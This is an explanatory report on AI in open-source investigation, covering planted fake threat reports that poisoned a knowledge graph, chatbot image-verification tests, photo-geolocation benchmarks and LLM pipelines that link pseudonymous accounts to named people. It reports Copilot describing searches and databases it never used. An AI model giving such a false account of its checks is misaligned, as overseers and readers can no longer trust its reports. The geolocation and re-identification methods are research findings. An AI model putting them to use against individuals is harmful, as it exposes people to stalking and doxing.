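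A simple calculation shows why long investigations are fragile. Suppose an investigation has ten steps, an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the conclusion. If mistakes are independent, meaning that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a correct conclusion is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a report depends on ten steps, each independently correct 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake makes the conclusion wrong, about four reports in ten would be wrong. If the agent's own checks caught and corrected half of the mistakes, each step would be correct 97.5 per cent of the time, and the chance of a correct conclusion would be about 78 per cent.

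The Tow Center's results suggest that mistakes are not independent. Suppose a system gets the place, the date and the photographer right 90 per cent of the time each. If its mistakes were independent, 73 per cent of its answers would be right on all three counts, and only one in a thousand would be wrong on all three. If a mistake about the place always led to mistakes about the other two, and there were no other mistakes, 90 per cent of answers would be entirely right and 10 per cent entirely wrong.

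That means there are fewer flawed answers, but they are harder to spot. A date and a photographer that fit the Venice floods would agree with each other and with the stated place, so an editor who checked only for consistency would find nothing wrong.

### Planted reports and AI-made images

The mistakes so far have been accidental, but anyone can also deliberately post a false report where a collection system will find it. Ranade and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on genuine cyber threat reports and having it write fake ones. They fed the fakes into a system that builds a knowledge graph, and the graph then contained false information about attacks, according to *Generative AI for Cyber Threat-Hunting in 6G-enabled IoT Networks* (2023).

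Palmieri and colleagues also showed genuine and fake reports to ten professional threat hunters, who look for intruders in computer networks. They report that the threat hunters accepted most of the fakes as true, at about the same rate as the genuine reports. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the fakes were generated with GPT-2, whose output was very weak by present standards, so spotting fakes has probably become harder since.

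Collected material can be false even when no attacker planted it. The survey cites an analysis by Niu and colleagues of 1.96 million tweets, many about the war in Ukraine, from 48 online communities of OSINT and threat-intelligence professionals. The analysis classified about 9 per cent of the tweets as misinformation. A system that collected such posts without checking them would have those errors in its input, in addition to any its model made.

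*Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) proposed an automatic reputation check to vet sources before a system stores what they publish. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) describes a classifier for this task, trained on 1,206 Reddit posts, that uses features of both the post and its author. Such a filter may stop a new account with no history, but it works less well when a respected account repeats a false story or an unknown source posts a valuable tip.

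Images and video cause similar problems. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), during the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, Iran posted fake clips of missile strikes on Tel Aviv, and Israel posted AI-made videos of protests in Tehran. Some AI systems labelled fake material as genuine even when the manipulation was obvious.

Models can also fail on images from their own company's software. Chatbots failed to recognise a viral photograph as fake, and AFP (2025) traced it to a web developer in the Philippines who had made it with Google's image generator. AFP also found, in the same investigation, that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot labelled a fake protest image as genuine. Gemini did better in five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, using images from a newer version of Google's generator. It recognised all five after the testers had removed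 the visible watermarks, but it did poorly on videos made with OpenAI's Sora.

### Tests on photographs and breaking news

The Tow Center tested seven chatbots on ten genuine, widely published photographs. Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5 per cent, gave the correct place, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, got just over a quarter right. The researchers chose events that often attract misinformation, so the rate may be lower than it would be for ordinary pictures.

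Much of the failure comes from how the chatbots searched. Conventional reverse image search compares the picture itself with stored images, but most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for the description. A description such as "a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling" fits many photographs, and one model mistook a house damaged in the 2023 Moroccan earthquake for a shelled building in Ukraine.

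Every model also labelled at least one genuine photograph as AI-generated. GPT-5 did so with a Reuters picture from Gaza, on the grounds that it could not find the image at any reputable news agency. Copilot's detailed account of verifying a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar cited searches and databases it had never used, and concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture in Moscow. A model's description of its own checks is therefore poor evidence that the checks took place.

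Newer tests give more mixed results. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026, based on BBC reports published the same day. The best systems answered more than 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 13 per cent when they had to write their own answers, another sign that multiple-choice tests overstate what models can do. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025, and the chatbots did better than the testers had expected.

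In a harder test that began in February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put claims to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their own checks. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about images. Most of the models they asked treated an AI-made picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

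Google objected that the trial used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and OpenAI said the setup differed from ordinary use of ChatGPT. Google added that Gemini consistently debunked the claims when the company retried them on its website. By then, however, Full Fact had published its articles, and several chatbots had already corrected themselves by citing them, though some repeated their mistakes and Grok made a new one.

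Chatbots may do well when they can find an existing reliable account, which would explain these results. Suzgun and colleagues asked about events that the BBC had reported, and the propaganda stories were mostly weeks or months old. Full Fact, by contrast, asked before its own checks were available. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that assistants in an earlier study by 22 public broadcasters had particular difficulty with fast-moving stories, which fits this explanation. OSINT investigators often work on questions that no reliable publication has answered yet.

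Longer answers also have more room for error. The evaluation company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. An answer with a single error counts towards that figure, so most individual statements could still be true.

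### What good verification requires

The most widely used standard for this kind of work is the Berkeley Protocol, published in 2020 by the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers digital investigations of possible crimes and human rights abuses. Investigators who follow it examine each item's source, digital file and content. For a video of an explosion, they would ask who first posted it and whether that person could have been there, look for signs of editing, and compare the visible buildings and weather with other evidence of the place and time.

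The protocol also requires investigators to save the pages they find, with the address and time of capture, and to record a digital fingerprint that will reveal any later change to the file. Another person can then repeat the check even if the original disappears. Palmieri and colleagues found no system in their survey that kept such copies of its sources, so an agent's report may cite a page that has changed or disappeared by the time a reader follows the link.

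The agent's software could do much of this by saving every page and recording every search. The record has to come from the software because a model's own account can be false, as Copilot's invented searches show.

Independent reference material helps as well. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends giving models a maintained database of evidence. Microsoft's analysts use an agent that compares its drafts with outside security databases and takes corrections from experts. Chen and colleagues write that this raised precision on technical traces by 26 percentage points, but their detailed results show gains of only 2 to 5 points. The extraction also took about four times as long with GPT-4o. The drafts improved more, with the accuracy score for GPT-4o's profiles of attackers rising from 1.5 to 2.7 out of 5.

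A checking system also has to resist pressure from its user. In *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues gave eight models a file of invented posts, records and articles about a fictional group, the CtrlZ Society. When the researchers mentioned that several analysts considered the group extremist, every model disagreed. But when they asked, with the evidence unchanged, for a summary asserting that the group was a credible and imminent threat, five of the eight complied, according to the results table, although the text of the paper describes most of the models as refusing. The study used older models such as Claude 3 and Qwen 2.5, but it is still sensible for users to ask what the evidence supports without supplying the conclusion.

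### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The survey recommends that AI systems collect and sort material while human analysts check the results and remain responsible for the report. This is close to current practice. The Association of British Investigators says most practitioners use AI for limited tasks, such as summarising documents and organising notes, and check the output carefully.

There are good reasons for the recommendation, but Palmieri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an inference and that none of the papers they surveyed tested it directly. One paper proposes points at which an analyst must approve an agent's work before it continues, but doesn't measure whether analysts notice the agent's mistakes. In another, ten experienced security professionals rated their familiarity with language models at a median of 2 out of 5.

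Ranade's threat hunters and the Forum AI study both illustrate the risk of relying on expertise alone. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that, in the Forum AI study, the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. A reviewer with little time would probably skip checking those answers.

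People and models can still make up for each other's gaps. One of Microsoft's experts had read several articles about an attack without noticing that many of the affected network devices came with an administrator account and a blank password, but the agent's draft included this detail. A trained fact-checker, in turn, would not have made the model's mistake of placing a Spanish flood in Venice because of a shirt.

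How much review helps depends on the share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose a report contains 20 statements, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of being false, as in Allam's test. Without review, 56 per cent of reports would contain at least one false statement. If reviewers caught half of them, 33 per cent of reports would still contain one, and if they caught nine in ten, about 8 per cent would. The difference matters most where a false statement names a suspect and could lead to a wrongful arrest. Palmieri and colleagues propose studies with at least 30 participants to measure how many errors analysts catch in AI-assisted reports.

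## Benchmarks: locating a photograph from its content

Geolocation means using what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. Investigators use it to check whether a video comes from the town named in its caption. A phone may store coordinates in an image file, but geolocation does not need them, so deleting them does not prevent it.

General-purpose models can now locate photographs from their content cheaply. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, after discarding pictures of famous landmarks. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model with access to web search, placed 26 per cent of the photographs within 1 km of the true location and 58 per cent within 25 km. The whole test cost $95, or about 18 cents a photograph.

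More powerful models approach the level of the best human players. In GeoGuessr, a game where players guess a location from street-level pictures, a perfect guess earns 5,000 points. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on rounds from the game's world championship finals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, compared with 4,770 for the better of the two finalists in each round.

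### How a photograph gives away its location

Some clues narrow the search to a region and others to a street. Vegetation, climate and terrain rule out most of the world. Road markings, building styles and the language on signs often point to a country. A shop name or a street sign can identify the exact location.

Shi and colleagues counted the clues in Gemini's reasoning. For photographs located within 1 km, the reasoning referred to signs in 69 per cent of cases, small pieces of infrastructure in 66 per cent and architecture in 56 per cent. For coarser but still correct answers, the most common clues were the type of environment (80 per cent), plants (75 per cent) and climate (75 per cent). The researchers had removed pictures that directly revealed their location, but evidently not all those with legible text.

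One photograph showed a shopping street with three shop names, all belonging to chains, so no single name was enough to identify the location. Gemini inferred the United States from the buildings and road markings, then Texas from the combination of shops, and then one development in Austin. It also suggested which apartment building the photographer had taken the picture from.

A model's explanation of how it located a photograph can be false, so it helps to alter the picture and see whether the answer changes. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The model correctly identified a church in Suzhou, China. When the researchers covered the church's steel cross, o3 could name only the city, which it inferred from the water and the skyline. In other pictures, covering one clue made little difference because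 several remained.

### Matching, map cells and reasoning

Researchers have tried three main approaches. Suppose a photograph shows the ferry terminal in Marrowby.

*Matching* compares the photograph with a database of images whose locations are known and returns the location of the most similar one. It fails if nobody has photographed the place before, or if another place looks much the same.

*Classification* divides the world map into cells and trains a program to predict which cell a photograph was taken in. Large cells may give an answer no more precise than "this stretch of coast", while many small cells have too few training photographs for the program to learn from. *Thinking with Map* (2026) notes that both approaches depend heavily on their training data and adapt poorly to unfamiliar pictures.

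*Reasoning* uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The model might read part of a ferry company's name, then use what it learned in training to work out where the company operates and whether the coastline matches that area. It doesn't need to be trained specifically for geolocation. With tools, it can also look up the company's routes or check a map.

A standard set of 3,000 Flickr photographs allows a rough comparison of systems. *SpotAgent* (2026) reports that a matching system from 2017 located 7 per cent of them within 1 km, and that G3, a 2024 system that combines matching with a language model, located 17 per cent. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, located 19 per cent in tests by Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, published in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025). A small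 general model in the *SpotAgent* comparison located only 4 per cent, so reasoning does not guarantee a good result.

A model's accuracy also depends on its instructions. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini only for the location, it placed 8 per cent of their photographs within 1 km. Web search raised this to 11 per cent. Telling the model to list the clues first and then narrow the location from country to street raised it to 17 per cent. A test that uses a single plain question may therefore underestimate what a determined user could get from the same model.

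### Distance error and recall within N kilometres

The *distance error* is the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the guess and the true location. Researchers calculate it from the two pairs of coordinates:

d = 2r × arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here r is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude.

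*Recall within N kilometres* is the share of all test photographs with a distance error of N km or less. A guess within 1 km is roughly in the right street or neighbourhood, and a guess within 25 km is roughly in the right city.

Suppose a model guesses the locations of five photographs and its errors are 0.3, 0.9, 8, 40 and 6,000 km.

- Recall within 1 km is 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent.
- Recall within 25 km is 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent.
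- The median error, the middle value, is 8 km.
- The mean error is about 1,210 km, almost entirely because of the last photograph.

Real results are similarly uneven. In the test by Shi and colleagues, Gemini's median error was 9 km, but its mean error was 521 km. Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, suggest this is because a model gets very close when it finds a decisive clue, but may choose the wrong continent when it recognises only a general feature such as Spanish colonial architecture.

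If the model had declined to guess the location of the fifth photograph, the mean error of its answers would have fallen from 1,210 km to 12 km, but its recall within 1 or 25 km would have stayed the same. A low mean error can therefore mean that a model is accurate, or that it answers only for easy photographs.

The GeoGuessr score combines everything in one number. Players have worked out that it falls with distance approximately as follows:

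score = 5,000 × e^(−d / 1,492)

A guess that is 6,000 km off still earns about 90 points. Mao and colleagues gave no points for declining to answer, so on their benchmark a wild guess always scores higher than "I do not know".

### Agents that can look around

Most older tests supply a single fixed picture. Mao and colleagues instead put their agents in an offline copy of Google Street View, where they could turn, zoom and walk for up to 40 steps. In the championship rounds, Claude Opus 4.8's average score corresponds to an error of 207 km, and the human finalists' average score to 70 km. The finalists had one minute and placed their guess on a map, while the agents had more opportunity to explore but had to state coordinates without a map.

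The best agents hardly moved. Opus 4.8's score rose to 4,646, equivalent to an error of about 110 km, when it could not move, and most of the other models tested this way also improved. Moving used up steps, and some agents ran out before giving an answer.

*GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) found more benefit from exploration in tests on 1,200 locations in 100 cities. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 84 km when it received eight fixed views in one combined image, and 5 km when it chose its own views. But GPT-5 Mini's mean error rose from 740 km to 900 km when it chose its own views. The two studies are compatible if looking closely at the immediate surroundings helps more than moving along the street. The combined images may also have made signs harder to read.

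Mukherjee and colleagues found that agents rarely recovered from a wrong first guess. Letting them take more steps did not solve this, and sometimes made an agent less likely to abandon the mistake. The same weakness led Grok to place the Valencia floods in Venice.

Web search had mixed effects as well. In the championship rounds, it nearly doubled Kimi K2.5's score, mainly because the model stopped declining to answer, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored zero in all 42 rounds with search. Mao and colleagues explain that search lowers the scores of agents that use up their steps searching instead of answering.

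Whether models outperform people depends on how skilled the people are. The six volunteers in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, who were beginners or intermediate players, had a median error of 996 km and named the right city in 7 per cent of rounds. All the models did better than that when exploring within the eight-step limit, but they would still have lost to a championship finalist.

Even strong models are much better at naming countries than streets. In Mao and colleagues' test, the five models that were best at naming places identified the country in 81 to 89 per cent of the questions that asked for it, but identified only three to five of the 11 streets.

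### Why the same model scores 61 per cent and 12 per cent

In 2025, Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of photographs. GPT-4.1 did best, placing 61 per cent of pictures resembling social media posts within 1 km. On street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6 per cent within 100 km.

Visible text probably explains much of the gap. About 85 per cent of the social-media-like pictures contain text, such as a restaurant's name, and roughly half come from the United States. The street views are a random sample from a collection that covers 225 countries and territories and includes many rural roads. Grainge and colleagues also suspect that the models' training data contained more pictures of people and their surroundings than of empty roads. They did not test these explanations separately.

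How difficult a street view is to locate depends on where it was taken and how much scenery is visible. Zhang and Cheng tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 300 panoramas from large cities, each combining views in four directions, and it placed 49 per cent of them within 1 km of their true location.

| Photographs | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Social-media-like pictures, most with text (Grainge and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 61% within 1 km |
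| Street panoramas from large cities (Zhang and Cheng) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% within 1 km |
| Ordinary outdoor photographs without landmarks (Shi and colleagues) | Gemini-3-Flash with search | 26% within 1 km |
| Flickr photographs (Grainge and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 19% within 1 km |
| Street views from around the world (Grainge and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% within 100 km |

The 61 per cent figure is less precise than it looks. Grainge and colleagues describe a set of 1,000 social-media-like pictures, but every model's score is a whole percentage, which would be very unlikely unless they rounded the scores or used a sample of about 100. With 100 pictures, the margin of error would be around ten percentage points either way, and GPT-4.1's one-point lead over two other models would be too small to show that it performed better.

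### Refusals can hide ability

Some models scored badly because they would not answer. OpenAI's o4-mini placed only 24 per cent of the social-media-like pictures within 1 km, but across the four sets it gave no usable location 61 per cent of the time, often because it refused. If it failed equally often on the social-media-like set and those failures counted as misses, it was within 1 km for about 62 per cent of the pictures for which it gave coordinates, which would put it level with GPT-4.1. Similarly, o3 failed 33 per cent of the time and scored 37 per cent, yet it was the best of the 25 models at naming cities and countries.

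The same thing happened in the newer test by Mao and colleagues, where 46 per cent of all attempts at the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the agent declined to answer or ran out of steps. On the locations the researchers chose themselves, Grok 4.3 averaged 1,547 points overall but 4,419 when it answered. Models may answer mainly the easier questions, so this does not prove Grok would do as well on the rest.

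A low score therefore does not show that a model is safe. A model that refuses a request may answer it after the user changes the wording or the company updates the model. In the study by Luo and colleagues, several models answered questions they had previously left unanswered when they were instructed to reason about the clues first.

Users can also get around a company's restrictions on its own model by switching to an open model, which anyone can download and run. According to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity*, a small open model named the right city in 73 per cent of cases on its developers' own benchmark, compared with 79 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67 per cent for GPT-5.

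### Captions and the pull of large cities

People usually post photographs with some text. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) introduces KoreaGEO, a set of 1,080 South Korean street views, to test the effect of captions. Each model received every picture three times: alone, with an everyday caption, and with a caption that revealed the place or its surroundings.

| Share placed within 1 km | Picture alone | Everyday caption | Revealing caption |
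|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 17% | 56% |
| o3 | 10% | 14% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 6% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 3% | 3% | 22% |

A revealing caption made more difference than the choice of model. The tiny GPT-4.1 nano did better with such a caption than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the picture alone. Everyday captions helped some models and misled others, perhaps because a phrase such as "a convenience store near a subway" fits too many places.

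The size of the improvement depends on how much the captions disclosed. A caption that names a neighbourhood already narrows the location considerably. The captions were also written by o3, so they may not resemble what people post. The test does show that removing coordinates from a picture does little to hide where it was taken if the text beside it names the area.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models guessed Seoul for many pictures taken in smaller cities. On average, the models placed 37 per cent of urban scenes and 14 per cent of rural ones within 20 km of the correct location. Pictures with foreign text, mostly in Latin script, were easier for the models than pictures with Korean text.

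To measure how strongly guesses cluster in a few cities, the researchers used entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of guesses that name city i. H would be 2 if a model spread its guesses evenly over four cities, and 5 if it spread them evenly over 32. H was 5.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.91 for Qwen2-VL-72B, a Chinese model. Qwen's guesses were therefore slightly more concentrated than an even spread over four Korean cities.

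Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar bias in favour of developed regions. An answer of "Seoul" is therefore weaker evidence for an investigator than the name of a small town, because models often answer "Seoul" when their confidence is low. The bias also means the technology may be least useful for verifying events in the places that receive the least news coverage.

### Photographs that people would consider private

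Luo and colleagues built a test that more closely resembles a stranger studying someone's photographs. They took 500 pictures in California with iPhones, including selfies and pictures of homes, and staged more than 100 scenes. A guess counted as correct if it fell within 564 metres of the true location, the radius within which California's privacy law treats location as sensitive.

With one guess per picture, o3 succeeded in 15 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20 per cent. The 268 online workers in the comparison, who could search the internet but had little experience of geolocation, succeeded in 6 per cent. With three guesses, o3 reached 20 per cent.

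The models' average success rate was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes without people than for selfies in public places, and another three points lower for pictures of homes with a person in them. Reflections were harder still, and under the one-guess rule the models succeeded with under 4 per cent of such pictures. The researchers included reflections because a stalker had reportedly found a Japanese singer in 2019 through a reflection in her eyes. Her case shows that a persistent person could do this without AI, while the models were still poor at it in 2025.

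Tools made a large difference in a smaller test, which used 50 further pictures, taken from Google Street View, of people in residential surroundings across the United States. With web search and other tools, o3 succeeded on 17 pictures (34 per cent), compared with 8 (16 per cent) without them. Because these counts are small, the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Bellingcat's trials

Bellingcat has tested chatbots on the kind of task its investigators perform. In 2023, GIJN published Bellingcat's finding that Microsoft's Bing chatbot imitated the investigators' methods but could not locate images on its own. By April 2025, Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, was saying that the models had improved dramatically (quoted in Willison, 2025). He compared them to an electric whisk, which does the same job faster but still leaves the cook to check the result.

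Two months later Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 travel photographs each and compared them with Google Lens, a conventional reverse image search tool. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens and the rest did worse. The best was o4-mini-high, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Its model family looked weak in the study by Grainge and colleagues because it so often refused to answer.

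With 25 photographs, each success changes a score by four percentage points, so a narrow win is weak evidence that one tool is better. The comparison is still valuable because it includes the search engine that investigators would otherwise use. Most academic benchmarks compare models only with one another or with human players, so they do not show how much a model adds to an existing search engine. Bellingcat repeated the trial after two months because new models had already appeared.

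### Benefits, stalking and what the benchmarks leave out

Even an unreliable model can help an investigator verify war footage. The footage usually comes with a claimed location, and the model may suggest another one to check. The investigator can then compare buildings and roads with satellite images, so a wrong suggestion mostly wastes time. Mukherjee and colleagues also mention disaster response, where rescuers may receive photographs of damage without coordinates. But Street View shows places on an ordinary day, and a model that recognises an intact street may not recognise it after a bombardment or a flood.

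Police could also use geolocation to find an abused child when a photograph is their only lead. Such photographs often show private rooms, and the benchmarks provide almost no evidence on those. Shi and colleagues used only outdoor photographs, and Luo and colleagues excluded private interiors for legal and ethical reasons. It is therefore also unclear how easily a stalker could locate someone from a picture taken in a bedroom.

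The risk of stalking is serious but hard to quantify. Shi and colleagues cite a US government estimate that stalkers used technology against 2.7 million people in the country in 2019. The estimate covers every kind of technology and does not show how many stalkers worked from photographs. Even an approximate location can cause harm. If someone has secretly moved to escape a violent partner, the name of their new city may be enough to endanger them.

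Most benchmarks also underestimate what an attacker could learn, because they test each photograph in isolation. A real account may contain dozens of pictures from the same neighbourhood. If a model had a 26 per cent chance of locating each picture within 1 km, and the chances were independent, it would locate at least one of five pictures 78 per cent of the time. Pictures from one street share clues, so the true figure would probably be lower. However, if several guesses fell in the same area, an attacker would have more reason to trust them. Captions, an employer's name or a match from a face search would narrow the area further.

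The benchmarks also poorly measure the harm from confident errors. In the test by Shi and colleagues, Gemini missed by more than 25 km for 42 per cent of the photographs and by more than 2,500 km for 5 per cent. Recall counts a wrong location the same as no answer, and the GeoGuessr score rewards it. A journalist who relies on a wrong location may accuse the wrong army unit of an attack, and an angry crowd may turn up at the home of someone with no connection to the person in the picture.

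## Controlled experiments: linking pseudonymous accounts to people

Re-identification, also called deanonymisation, means linking a pseudonymous or anonymised text or account to a named person. People who post under an invented username usually rely on practical obscurity, since few strangers would spend a day working out who they are. In a controlled experiment, researchers hide a link they already know and test how often a system recovers it, so they can count both correct and incorrect identifications.

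### Early attacks on tables of data

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from the 1990 US census that 87 per cent of the population probably had a unique combination of postcode, date of birth and sex. Many states were collecting hospital records that listed these details without names. For $20, Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same details with names and addresses. Anyone with both lists could look for matching entries to try to identify patients.

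This works because there are far more possible combinations than people. Cambridge had five postcodes, so with two sexes and 100 years of birthdays there were 5 × 2 × 36,500 = 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. If every combination were equally likely, about 86 per cent of voters would have one to themselves. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated the national estimate with the 2000 census and got 63 per cent, which is lower but still a majority.

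People's tastes can also identify them. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings from 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, compared the few ratings an attacker might know with every record, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. Their program reported a match only if the closest record was clearly a better fit than the second closest. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99 per cent of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days.

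In that test, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix records themselves. Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the records with a few dozen public profiles from the film website IMDb and found two very strong matches, but they could not confirm them.

Both attacks needed structured data, meaning tables with corresponding columns, so that a program could compare dates of birth or ratings directly. Forum posts lack this structure. One post may complain about the ferry to work and another may mention a degree in geology, and until recently a person had to read both to see that they narrowed down who the author could be.

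Language models can do this reading, and they also reduce the expertise an attacker needs when the data is already in a table. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 subscribers, using agents given only general instructions in plain language. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79 per cent of the time, the older method 56 to 60 per cent, and Claude 4.5 53 per cent. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

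### How to test without exposing anyone

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on ordinary posts. The researchers could not easily check matches for people who are really anonymous, because nobody has a list of their identities and making one would expose them.

Their main solution was to start with people who were not anonymous. Some users of Hacker News, a technology forum, link from their forum page to their profile on LinkedIn, a professional network where people use their real names. The researchers had a language model summarise each user's posts and remove names, web addresses, usernames and anything else that would lead straight to the person. The summaries still included universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The researchers then tested whether a system could reconnect each forum account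 to its LinkedIn profile.

The researchers also split the histories of individual accounts on the discussion site Reddit in two and treated the parts as accounts of different people. This gave them thousands of pairs for which they knew the correct match.

### An agent with web search

In the simplest experiment, an agent received the edited summary of a Hacker News user and searched the web for the person behind it. Out of 338 users, it named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and it abstained on 86. (These figures add up to 337, so one case is missing from the published count.)

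- Precision was 226 / (226 + 25), or 90 per cent.
- Recall was 226 / 338, or 67 per cent.

The agent did less well on Reddit. It correctly identified 13 of 25 users of academic communities and misidentified five, a precision of 72 per cent. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice, it correctly identified nine and misidentified one. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many of the career posts were too generic to identify anyone because they did not mention employers or projects.

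All these people had revealed their names somewhere, except the participants in a set of interviews about AI use that Anthropic published in December 2025 after removing some identifying details. The set contains 1,250 transcripts, 125 of them from scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 of the scientists' interviews that seemed to discuss published work, and an agent matched six of them to a specific publication. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. A match does not always identify the speaker, because a paper may have several authors, but some of the six publications were theses with a single author.

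Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It proposed 11 names, and they judged nine correct. Ko and colleagues independently confirmed six, but could not tell whether these were the same people Li had found. All these counts depend on the researchers' judgement of whether the evidence fits. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested all 1,250 transcripts and found that results can also change from run to run.

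The interviews are a more realistic test than edited forum profiles, but they were unusually revealing because an AI interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to final result. According to Li, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and it called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

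An agent's success depends partly on the search engine, and a single run gives only one combination of precision and recall. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a fixed four-stage pipeline and could test each stage separately. For each of 987 LinkedIn profiles, they searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the one belonging to the same person. In this version, the attacker already knows the person's name and wants to find what they write under a pseudonym.

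1. *Extract.* A language model reads each account's posts and writes a short biography from them. It also summarises the jobs and education on the LinkedIn profile.
2. *Search.* The system turns every summary into a vector, as COSINT-Agent did with its event descriptions, and keeps the 100 accounts most similar to the profile. This is cheap enough to do for the whole pool.
3. *Reason.* A language model compares the 100 candidates with the profile and picks the likeliest one or none. A stronger model then examines the chosen pair more closely.
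4. *Calibrate.* The stronger model states how confident it is, and the system reports only matches above a chosen level, abstaining on the rest.

Suppose the LinkedIn profile belongs to an engineer who studied in Lisbon and now works at the port of Marrowby. The search stage might return 100 people who write about ships. In the reasoning stage, a model could identify one who misses Portuguese food and complains about living in a small harbour town.

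The table shows how many of the 987 people each method found at three levels of precision. The classical method adapts the Netflix attack.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Extract, search and reason | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99 per cent precision, the classical method found one person, search found 43, and search with reasoning found 445 and named about four wrong accounts. Lowering the precision to 90 per cent would add 90 correct matches and about 55 wrong ones.

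The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how well the classical method can work. To use it here, the researchers had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers and programming languages, which people describe differently on the two sites. The same approach worked very well on clean ratings. The advantage of language models is mainly that they can handle messy text.

The 45.1 per cent recall is also uncertain. In a separate analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0 per cent at the same precision and number of candidates, without explaining the difference. At this precision, four or five confident mistakes determine the cut-off, so one or two more could change recall considerably.

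### More candidates, more posts

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target. At 90 per cent precision, search with reasoning found 68.3 per cent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 per cent among 89,000. Search alone fell further, from 47.6 to 26.6 per cent. For the full method, Lermen and colleagues fitted the line

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

where N is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore costs about nine percentage points.

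How much a person has posted matters more. In another test, the researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in both the site's largest film community and at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts and used only the opinions on films.

| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
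| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
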